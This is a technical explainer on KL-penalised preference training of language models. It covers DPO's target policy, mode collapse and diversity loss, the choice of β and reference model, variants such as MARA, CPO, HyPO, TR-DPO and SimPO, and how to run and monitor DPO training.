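Suppose the reference policy gives a wrong answer half the time, one correct answer 45% of the time and another correct answer 5% of the time. Correct answers have a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. At β = 1, the target policy gives the common correct answer 66% of the time, the rare one 7% and the wrong one 27%. At β = 0.1, the figures are 90%, 10% and almost zero.

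As β falls, the wrong answer's probability approaches zero, but the ratio between the correct answers stays at 9 to 1 for every value of β. This matters most when an automatic checker supplies the reward, because every correct answer then scores the same. A correct solution that the reference rarely produces will stay rare relative to the standard one.

Only a difference in reward can change the odds. To make the two answers equally likely, the rare one needs an extra reward of β log 9, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1.

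### The target policy as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the target policy is easier to follow in terms of odds. The reference policy's odds of a over b are the prior odds, and exp((r(a) − r(b))/β) is the factor by which the evidence favours a over b.

This makes the formula's implications less surprising. A hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, and evidence that favours neither of two hypotheses does not change their odds.

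β sets how many times the reward is counted as evidence. Dividing the reward by a β of 0.1 has the same effect as seeing ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the original, and a β of 0.01 has the effect of seeing a hundred. Nothing in the preference data justifies the extra copies, because the developer chooses β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a very weak penalty amounts to taking the reward as absolute truth, while a strong one produces only a modest update.

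With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, letting β approach zero gives the reference model conditioned on success. A developer would get the same distribution by sampling from the reference model and discarding every failure. Korbak and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never swear. Responses with swearing drop to zero probability and the others keep their relative probabilities, so the text stays as fluent and varied as the reference model's responses without swearing.

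Korbak and colleagues point out that a policy trained without the penalty would collapse onto the highest-reward response even with a perfect reward or better exploration. They credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. With a graded reward and a small β, however, the penalty does less than they suggest. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the policy is nearly the same as one trained with no penalty.

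As Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, the Bayesian reading also gives little guidance on choosing β and does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments tends to grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference.

### Is reverse KL "mode-seeking"?

A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as a cluster of similar answers that a model often gives. Researchers commonly call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering, and infer that a reverse KL penalty makes a language model's answers less varied.

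Reverse KL is called mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering because of how each fits a simple distribution to a complicated one. When a single bell curve has to approximate a distribution with two separate peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve over one peak, because reverse KL heavily penalises any probability in the gap between them. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve across both peaks, because forward KL heavily penalises missing either one.

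*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) applies the labels to the penalty that keeps a policy near its reference. In its tests of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematical reasoning, a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one. The paper suggests that forward KL kept the model's output more random than was useful for mathematics.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the bell-curve intuition doesn't transfer so easily. The bell curve is fitted to match the other distribution in the KL term, whereas a policy under a KL penalty is meant to reach π*, not the reference. π* depends on the reward and β as well as the reference, and it may have one peak or several. The intuition also requires a model too simple to fit its target. If the model is flexible enough to match π* exactly, both directions of KL to π* are zero when it does, so minimizing either one preserves all the peaks.

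The target policy under a reverse KL penalty can have more variety than the reference. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows this for a desired distribution p made of two bell curves. Setting the reward to β log(p/π_ref) makes p the exact target policy. For the two correct answers at 9 to 1, the same construction gives the reward gap of 0.22 that makes them equally likely.

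GX-Chen and colleagues tested the odds formula on a small simulated policy that chooses among 100 tokens. Two groups of tokens had high rewards, 0.75 and 1, but the reference made each token in the higher-reward group about a seventh as likely as each token in the other. The formula predicts that, as β falls, the target will switch to favouring the higher-reward group at β = 0.132. In the simulation, the switch came between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With a forward KL penalty, the policy could also end up with one peak or two, depending on β. Under that penalty, tokens with equal rewards also keep their reference odds.

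The 2025 preprint concludes that variety depends mainly on β, reward gaps and reference odds, not on the direction of KL. The conference version, which GX-Chen and colleagues published in 2026, a little more cautiously lists the type of penalty among the things that jointly determine the target. The mode-seeking label is a poor guide to how varied a trained model will be, because the same reverse KL penalty can give a target of (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) or (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) in the three-response example.

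### Collapse in practice, and a correction to the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. They trained the model with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

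This is clear evidence of collapse, but the target policy doesn't fully explain it. The two answers have equal rewards, so the target keeps the original model's odds of answering 1 rather than 2. Unless those odds were already extreme, most of the runs collapsed further than the objective required. The runs that settled on 2 moved in the wrong direction.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the training process. A policy learns from its own samples, so its more common answers get more of the learning signal and become still more common. This feedback could push a run toward one of two equally good answers. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes a pressure that comes from maximising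 average reward, and it needs careful tuning to do so.

The two explanations are similar. In the paper's idealised model of training without a penalty, the log odds between two outcomes change at a constant rate proportional to their reward gap. After training for time t, the odds therefore have the same form as the odds formula, with t in place of 1/β. A long run with no penalty resembles a perfectly trained run with a tiny β, and stopping early resembles a larger β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance, and this resemblance may be why.

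GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the target policy treats all good responses equally. It works on each batch of sampled responses as follows:

1. Choose a reward threshold above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).
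4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

The new reward exactly cancels the higher probability that the reference policy gives to common responses. If the reference policy gives the two correct answers probabilities in a 9 to 1 ratio and β = 0.1, the common answer keeps its reward of 1 and the rare one gets 1.22, so the target policy gives them equal probability. In the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

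As a side effect, the bonus makes a barely acceptable answer as desirable as an excellent one, provided both are above the threshold. It also depends on the probability of the exact text, so it rewards unusual phrasings of familiar ideas as well as unusual ideas.

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on open-ended chat. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model, then generated ten responses to each test prompt. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm that also has no value model. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the quality of the test responses.

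| Model | Quality score | Distinct responses out of 10 | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Semantic diversity is the average difference in meaning between responses, as measured by a separate model. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it by about an eighth but hardly changed the number of distinct responses. MARA with reverse KL didn't recover the lost semantic diversity. Its count of distinct responses is only 0.26 above RLOO's, which is about the standard error of each count. The quality gains are more convincing, especially for the forward KL version.

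MARA's results in drug discovery were also modest. With a budget of 10,000 evaluations, a model that generates molecules found an average of 6,834 good ones with MARA and 6,569 with the standard algorithm, REINVENT. Under a stricter threshold, the figures were 1,235 and 1,098. But when one parameter was changed for both algorithms, REINVENT did better under that threshold, with 1,488 to MARA's 1,404. The experiments support the claim that the target can be changed easily, but they don't establish that changing it reliably produces much more variety in large models.

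### What DPO inherits from the argument

Rafailov and colleagues write that "DPO and PPO optimize the same objective", which is a convenient summary but hides an important difference. Discussions of mode-seeking often run together three quantities:

| Quantity | What it compares | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | The policy and the reference | The penalty, which helps to define π* |
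| KL(π‖π*) | The policy and the target | What online reinforcement learning minimises |
| DPO loss | Predicted and actual preferences on stored pairs | What DPO minimises |

The odds formula describes π*, so its consequences apply to DPO whenever DPO reaches π*. A small β still turns modest preferences into near-certainties, and two responses with equal rewards still keep the odds they had under the reference policy.

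The bell-curve argument is different because it concerns a model that cannot reach π*. Online reinforcement learning trains such a model to minimise KL(π‖π*), so the policy may concentrate on some of the target's peaks and miss others. DPO doesn't minimise this divergence, so there is no reason to expect the same behaviour from it.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO instead corresponds to minimising the forward KL, KL(π*‖π). They expect a model with limited capacity trained with DPO to spread across the target's peaks and put probability on poor responses between them. Their method, EXO, estimates the reverse KL to the target from stored responses, and outperformed DPO and PPO in their tests. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also links preference fitting to forward KL. Under its own assumption about how preferences arise,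 it proves a bound on the forward KL from the target for two new methods that maximise the likelihood of preferences.

The link with forward KL is only approximate for ordinary DPO. The one-parameter policy from Gopalan and colleagues' example shows the difference. It has three responses with rewards of (2, 3, 1), the reference finds them equally likely, and β is 1. The target is (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), which this policy cannot represent. Depending on what the training minimises, it settles at:

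| What the training minimises | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL to the target | (0.09, 0.66, 0.25) |
| Forward KL to the target | (0.15, 0.57, 0.29) |
| DPO loss, all three pairs equally common | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) |
| DPO loss, nearly all pairs compare the responses with rewards 2 and 1 | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) |

With an even mix of pairs, DPO spreads its probability more widely than either KL fit and is closer to the forward KL fit. With a lopsided mix, it concentrates its probability on the wrong response. Neither "mode-seeking" nor "mode-covering" therefore describes DPO in general.

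DPO can also overshoot the target when each pair has only one label, even if people like the two responses equally well. The result that equal rewards preserve the reference's odds assumes enough labels, or enough similar pairs, for the labels to split about evenly between equally liked responses.

### How much variety models lose

Slocum and colleagues compared DPO with SPL in several settings. When prompted for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, Mistral 7B trained with DPO often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, made the stories more varied but soon filled them with stray characters and non-words. SPL also made the stories more varied, but with less damage to the text.

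They also tested whether variety helps with mathematics, where repeating a solution wastes an attempt. Among 128 attempts by the DPO model, 30–40% of the solutions were repeats. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 48.8% for DPO and 58.3% for SPL with α = 1.1β. Simply raising DPO's temperature to 1.1 gave 54.1%, over half of that improvement. With a sampling method that discards very improbable tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems.

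When only one attempt counts and the favoured answer is usually correct, a concentrated policy does better than a more varied one. On easy GSM8K problems, DPO was right on the first try 34.2% of the time, compared with 24.3% for the same SPL model.

DPO also made the probabilities that the model gave its answers a less reliable guide to its accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. SPL made them more reliable without reducing accuracy. These results fit the odds formula, which predicts overconfidence at a small β. But an entropy bonus would probably increase variety whatever had reduced it, so SPL's success doesn't prove that the KL penalty was the cause.

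Preference training is also only one of several training stages, and the others may reduce diversity more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each stage for Olmo 3, a family of models with public checkpoints and training data. They generated 16 responses per prompt from 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks and calculated the average difference in meaning between the responses. The figures below are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

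| Version | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both versions. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions mainly to the training data. The Think model learned from examples by only two other models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct model learned from a wider range of sources, so DPO had more variety to remove. DPO slightly increased variety on a few mathematics and coding tasks.

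DPO normally uses the SFT model as its reference. If SFT has made one kind of answer rare, it stays rare under the odds formula unless its reward is higher. The final model can therefore have little variety even when DPO caused only a small part of the loss of variety. The Olmo comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because Karouzos and colleagues didn't vary β and the two versions used different preference pairs.

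The finished models' remaining variety was mostly in wording. Across the tasks, 16 responses from the pretrained model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings, compared with 1.8 from the finished models, while the range of words and phrases stayed about the same or grew. In creative writing, the number of distinct meanings fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

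Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues excluded these by measuring diversity among correct responses only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with only 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

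## Choosing the reference model and the penalty strength

The target policy depends on the reward, the reference model and β. Preference labels determine the reward, but the developer chooses the other two, so the same labels can produce quite different models.

### The usual reference

DPO normally starts from the SFT model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference. The copy's log-probabilities for the stored pairs never change, so a developer can calculate them once before the first update, as in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), instead of keeping the copy in memory.

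This choice suits the basic recipe, in which the SFT model also generated the responses. But developers often want to reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues advise using the SFT model that produced the data if it is available. If it isn't, they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses alone and use that as the reference. For 170,000 of Anthropic's dialogues, whose responses came from an unknown model, they fine-tuned the pretrained Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses and then ran DPO from that model.

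Fine-tuning the reference on the preferred responses reduces the mismatch between it and the unknown model that wrote the data. The mismatch matters because the loss depends only on the stored responses. If the reference gives them very low probability, training adjusts the odds between texts that the policy would almost never write. Its effect on the texts the policy does write then depends on how the network generalises. Fine-tuning only partly fixes this, since the unknown model wrote the rejected responses too.

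### How sensitive DPO is to β

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much β matters when the SFT model is the reference. They used two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained both on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs scored by GPT-4, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with its own. The scores below are win percentages, adjusted for GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

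| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text |

Both models did best with β well below 0.1, the value in their original DPO recipes. But the best β was close to values that failed. Halving Tulu 2's β from 0.02 to 0.01 lowered its score below what it was before DPO, and halving it again ruined the output.

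A smaller β made the policies better at ranking. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 43.5% of held-out pairs. This rose to 49.5% at β = 0.1 and 70.4% at β = 0.005. However, a smaller β also drastically changed the probabilities of a few tokens. The token that ends a response changed most, becoming much less probable, so answers grew longer. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it can allow extreme changes to individual tokens.

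Newer models are sensitive too. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) varied β and the learning rate together on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and compared the results partly by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was smaller, at 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model.

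For that model, β = 0.01 was best both for chat and for fixed tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, but the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the fixed tests. Good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or between preference datasets. The search need not take too much compute, because the ranking of settings was already informative after 20–30% of a run.

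### Why published values of β are hard to compare

Recent recipes use a wide range of penalty strengths. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) and the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) both used 0.1. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) chose 0.2 for paraphrase detection, though other values did nearly as well. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used 0.3 on four preference datasets. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) used 5. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* also used 5, following the recipe for OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3.

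A β of 5 looks like a far stronger penalty, but it belongs to a different loss. Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. The length-normalised version divides the total by the number of tokens, |y|, so the implicit reward becomes

(β/|y|) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

A β of 5 in the length-normalised loss gives the log-ratio the same weight as a β of 0.01 in the standard loss for a 500-token response, or 0.1 for a 50-token response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) also normalises by length, citing earlier advice that this generally works better.

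Even within the standard loss, β has a different effect on short and long responses. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward rises by 0.05 for a response of 50 tokens and by 0.5 for one of 500. Normalising removes this difference but changes the target policy, which becomes

π_ref(y|x) exp(|y| (r(x, y) − c(x))/β)

where c(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewards above or below c(x) now count for more in longer responses, so this is no longer the exact solution of the reverse KL objective.

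The effect of a given β also depends on how consistently the labellers choose, because reward gaps are measured in log-odds. The gap between two responses is 1 if 73% of labels favour one of them, and 2.9 if 95% do. At β = 0.1, the target policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the favoured response by e¹⁰ in the first case and e²⁹ in the second. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) expresses this dependence as β = λ/s, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty and s is the amount of noise in the labels.

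Kruzhilov also points out that β affects the speed of training. At the start of a run, the gradient is proportional to β, so lowering β without changing the learning rate makes the updates smaller. AdamW, the usual optimiser, hides some of this effect because it rescales its updates. With plain gradient descent, the policy moved furthest from the reference at an intermediate β, not at the smallest. A smaller β permits a larger departure from the reference, as is usually said, but it can also slow the policy's progress. This slowing may explain why *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* describes a smaller β as weakening the preference signal.

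A published β is only a starting point for tuning. It is most useful when it comes from experiments with the same form of the loss and responses of similar length. The learning rate needs to be tuned along with β.

### A stronger reference

The reference can be a different model from the one being trained. Liu and colleagues trained the same two starting models but took the reference probabilities from stronger ones, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40). The table gives the best score across the values of β they tried.

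| Model in training | Reference: its own SFT model | Reference: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Reference: Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the model being trained. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 scored lower after DPO than before. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models need to be similar, though four combinations are too few to establish this. The models don't need to share a tokenizer, since Tulu 2 improved slightly with a Llama 3 reference, which uses a different one.

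With the references that helped, the best β was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the SFT model was the reference. This makes sense because a policy has less to gain from moving away from a better reference. The Mistral model still scored 18.74 at β = 10, where the labels have little influence on the target, so much of its improvement probably came from imitating the stronger model. Its best score was slightly below that of its reference. A developer with access to a stronger model of the same size and family could simply start from that model.

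### When the reference favours the rejected response

Reference models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Suppose the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are 1 to 100, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5. The target policy multiplies those odds by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, according to the odds formula. The odds are then about 1 to 13.5, so even a perfectly trained policy would favour the rejected response.

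The target policy ranks the preferred response first only if

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β

In the example, this requires a β below 0.22.

Reference models often rank pairs wrongly. Liu and colleagues' SFT models did so on about 56% of held-out pairs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 45% in UltraFeedback even when the reference came from SimPO, which directly trains a model to rank preferred responses first.

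These figures are less alarming than they look, because comparing the probabilities of two exact texts is weak evidence of which kind of answer a model usually gives. A longer response usually has a lower probability whatever its quality, but a detailed answer can be worded in many more ways than a curt one. A model may therefore give detailed answers more often even though each exact text is less probable.

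### Does a wrong ranking break the equivalence with RLHF?

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. By their central theorem, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the inequality above holds for every pair in the dataset, meaning that the best policy under RLHF ranks the preferred response first in each pair.

The 1 to 100 example violates this condition, but the two methods still agree. DPO's derivation replaces the reward gap with a difference in log-odds between the target and the reference:

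0.5 × [log(1/13.5) − log(1/100)] = 0.5 × 2 = 1

This is the correct reward gap, even though both policies favour the rejected response, because the replacement is an identity that holds whichever response is more probable. With enough labels, 73% of them favouring y_w, the DPO loss on this pair is lowest when the margin is 1, which gives the policy odds of 1 to 13.5. The RLHF optimum has the same odds and so the same wrong ranking.

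In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the replacement is valid for either ranking. They still argue that the DPO loss keeps falling as y_w becomes more probable, so DPO pushes the odds toward infinity while RLHF stops at a finite value. One-sided labels cause this overshoot, which also affects pairs that meet the condition.

Their proof that the condition is necessary has the same problem. They take the RLHF optimum, raise the odds of y_w slightly and show that the DPO loss falls. This step never uses the fact that the condition fails, so it would also work when the condition holds, which would contradict the other half of the theorem. The calculation leaves out the 27% of labels that favour y_l, which would push the odds back down. A reward model trained on one-sided labels would overshoot in the same way.

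The paper shows that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A policy can improve on the reference for every pair, and even reach the optimum, while still giving many rejected responses a higher probability than the preferred ones. This is a limitation of the objective that DPO and RLHF share, so a developer who wants the preferred response ranked first regardless of the reference needs a different objective.

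Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The estimate relies on an average reward gap of only 0.02, which corresponds to a preference of 50.5% to 49.5%. Real preferences are probably stronger. If the gaps were about 1, and the reference log-odds followed a normal distribution with the spread they report, the share would be lower but still substantial, at about 37%.

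### Giving those pairs more weight

Yang and colleagues' remedy is Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO). It adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for giving y_w a higher log-probability than y_l. In the resulting loss, they subtract an extra amount from the margin:

γ (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

The policy then has to favour y_w more strongly to reach the same loss, and γ sets how much more. The formula as written is unusable for real text, because a response with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ would contribute e¹⁰⁰. A working version has to rescale the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens.

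With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO scored 26.57 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 25.09. The difference was clearer on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, where CPO scored 32.6 and DPO 28.9. The 90% confidence intervals for the Arena-Hard scores do not overlap, though the gap between them is small.

CPO had a much larger advantage when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference. They fine-tuned it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO scored 15.5 to 17.2 on AlpacaEval 2, while CPO scored 24.3 to 27.6. This is good evidence that CPO protects against a bad reference, although few developers would start from a model trained to give bad answers.

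Yuan and colleagues propose a simpler change, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), which treats the reference as neutral whenever it favours the rejected response:

−log σ( β [log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))] )

HyPO's loss on the other pairs is the same as DPO's. For example, if β = 1 and training has raised the policy's log-odds on a pair from the reference value of −3 to −1, the policy still favours the rejected response, but the pair's weight in DPO's gradient has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, compared with 0.73 in HyPO.

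HyPO also changes the final policy. In the 1 to 100 example, 73% of the labels favour y_w, and HyPO ignores the reference odds only for those labels. Its loss is lowest when the policy's odds are about 3.5 to 1 in favour of y_w, whereas DPO's loss is lowest at 13.5 to 1 against.

In a matched run on Llama-3-8B, HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and it won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons. Yuan and colleagues report a larger average improvement of 41.2% across their main tests, but in those tests they also gave HyPO a better reference and a fixed extra margin. On the Llama 3 models, this full version averaged 8.9 points more than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with 4.7 points coming from the change to the reference odds.

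Yang and colleagues tested the same change as a baseline, and it scored 23.86, while CPO scored 33.97. They used a newer judge for this test and didn't list a DPO score with these two, so the result doesn't show whether the change improved on DPO.

Both remedies depend on correct labels. If the reference strongly favours the "rejected" response, the label may be wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could amplify such errors. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee better writing. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Mistral model ranked the most pairs correctly at β = 0.005, but its score after DPO was also lowest at that setting.

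### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) in 2024. It moves the reference model toward the policy during training, either by copying the policy at intervals or by gradually blending the policy's weights into the reference model's.

If training reaches the target before each copy, the odds in the 1 to 100 example grow by a factor of 7.4 every round. They rise to 1 to 13.5, then to 1 to 1.8, then to 4 to 1 in favour of y_w. Three rounds at β = 0.5 have the same target as a single round at β = 0.17.

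If the developer updates the reference model during training, the penalty limits how far the policy moves between those updates but not how far it moves in total. PPO's clipping is similar in this respect. Total drift depends on how often the developer updates the reference and how long the run lasts.

### Dropping the reference

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, has no reference model at all. In Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, its loss is equivalent to

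−log σ( β [ log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| − m ] )

The first two terms are the average per-token log-probabilities of the two responses, and m is the lead that the preferred response should have. This loss does not penalise drift from the original model. Drift is limited only because the gradient shrinks once the lead exceeds m, and because training starts at the SFT model, uses a small learning rate and stops early. Im and colleagues reintroduce the reference model by penalising changes in the pair's combined probability relative to it. They found that this improved the trade-off between chat quality and general ability.

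ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne in the same year, combines a preference loss with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The supervised part keeps the policy close to those responses but not to the original model. A developer can use both constraints. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* keeps DPO's reference model and adds a supervised term with a weight of 0.2, which it describes as crucial for performance.

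Liu and colleagues tested DPO without a reference model. The implicit reward then becomes β log π(y|x). They prove that this corresponds to maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, as if the reference gave every possible text the same probability. On the Mistral model, the best reference-free version scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were twice as long. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, which is higher than the 13.42 of Zephyr, a published DPO model with β = 0.1, but lower than DPO with a well-chosen β.

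More recent comparisons are kinder to SimPO and TR-DPO. Yuan and colleagues obtained these AlpacaEval 2 scores, where "base" means that they did the supervised fine-tuning themselves and "instruct" means that they started from the developer's finished chat model:

| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
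| TR-DPO | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO (full version) | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

TR-DPO and SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, though the search for DPO's β covered only 0.01 and 0.1. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO led DPO by much less, 25.91 to 25.09, and ORPO scored only 17.29.

The two groups' DPO scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 40.9 and 25.1, differ by more than DPO differs from any of these alternatives within either study. Both groups used the same starting model, benchmark and judge, so the difference must come from the training data, the settings or how they generated answers. Such details can matter more than the choice of loss, so a developer whose DPO run gives poor results should tune β and the learning rate before replacing or removing the reference model.

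## Running the training and reading its curves

The DPO loss is a poor guide for comparing runs when tuning β and the learning rate, because it can fall steadily while the policy becomes less likely to give the responses that people preferred.

### One training step

For each pair in a batch, a step works as follows:

1. Run the policy on the prompt followed by the preferred response, and add up the log-probabilities it gives to the response's tokens. Do the same for the rejected response. Prompt tokens don't count.
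2. Get the same two sums from the reference model, or look them up if an earlier pass has stored them.
3. For each response, subtract the reference's sum from the policy's. This gives two log-ratios.
4. Subtract the rejected log-ratio from the preferred one and multiply by β. The result is the margin, m.
5. Calculate the loss, −log σ(m), and average it over the batch.
6. Calculate the gradient of the loss and update the policy's parameters. The reference model stays as it is.

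Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs and the RMSprop optimiser, and raised the learning rate from 0 to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. They set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation.

If the reference is a copy of the starting policy, both log-ratios are zero at the first step, so every margin should be zero and the loss should be log 2, or about 0.693. Any other value usually points to a mistake, such as loading the wrong reference.

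### The gradient and its weight

The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the margin contains only the policy's:

∇m = β [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). By the chain rule,

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The bracket is the direction that raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, and it equals the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the opposite label. It is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0. It falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, and rises to 0.88 at −2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints the weight with the two responses swapped, which would make it grow with the margin. The formula in the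 main text is the correct one.)

The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, each step would raise log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). That difference has no upper bound, because the log-probability of the rejected response can fall without limit.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this unweighted objective, known as unlikelihood training, as a baseline. The model wrote "girl when when when" and kept repeating "when" when asked to summarise a Reddit post about a relationship. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was mostly meaningless. The weight prevents this by shrinking once a pair has a large margin. However, it depends only on the margin, so it puts no direct limit on how far either log-probability can fall.

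### What to log

| Quantity | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred responses | Whether they are becoming more or less likely | Where any lost probability has gone |
| Log-probability of rejected responses | How far training has pushed them down | Whether good responses have fallen with them |
| Margin | How well the policy separates pairs, relative to the reference | A fall in both responses, or a few huge margins behind a good average |
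| Pair accuracy on held-out data | Whether the separation carries over to new pairs | Pairs where the rejected response is still the more probable one |
| Length of new responses | Whether answers are growing longer | Whether they are any better |

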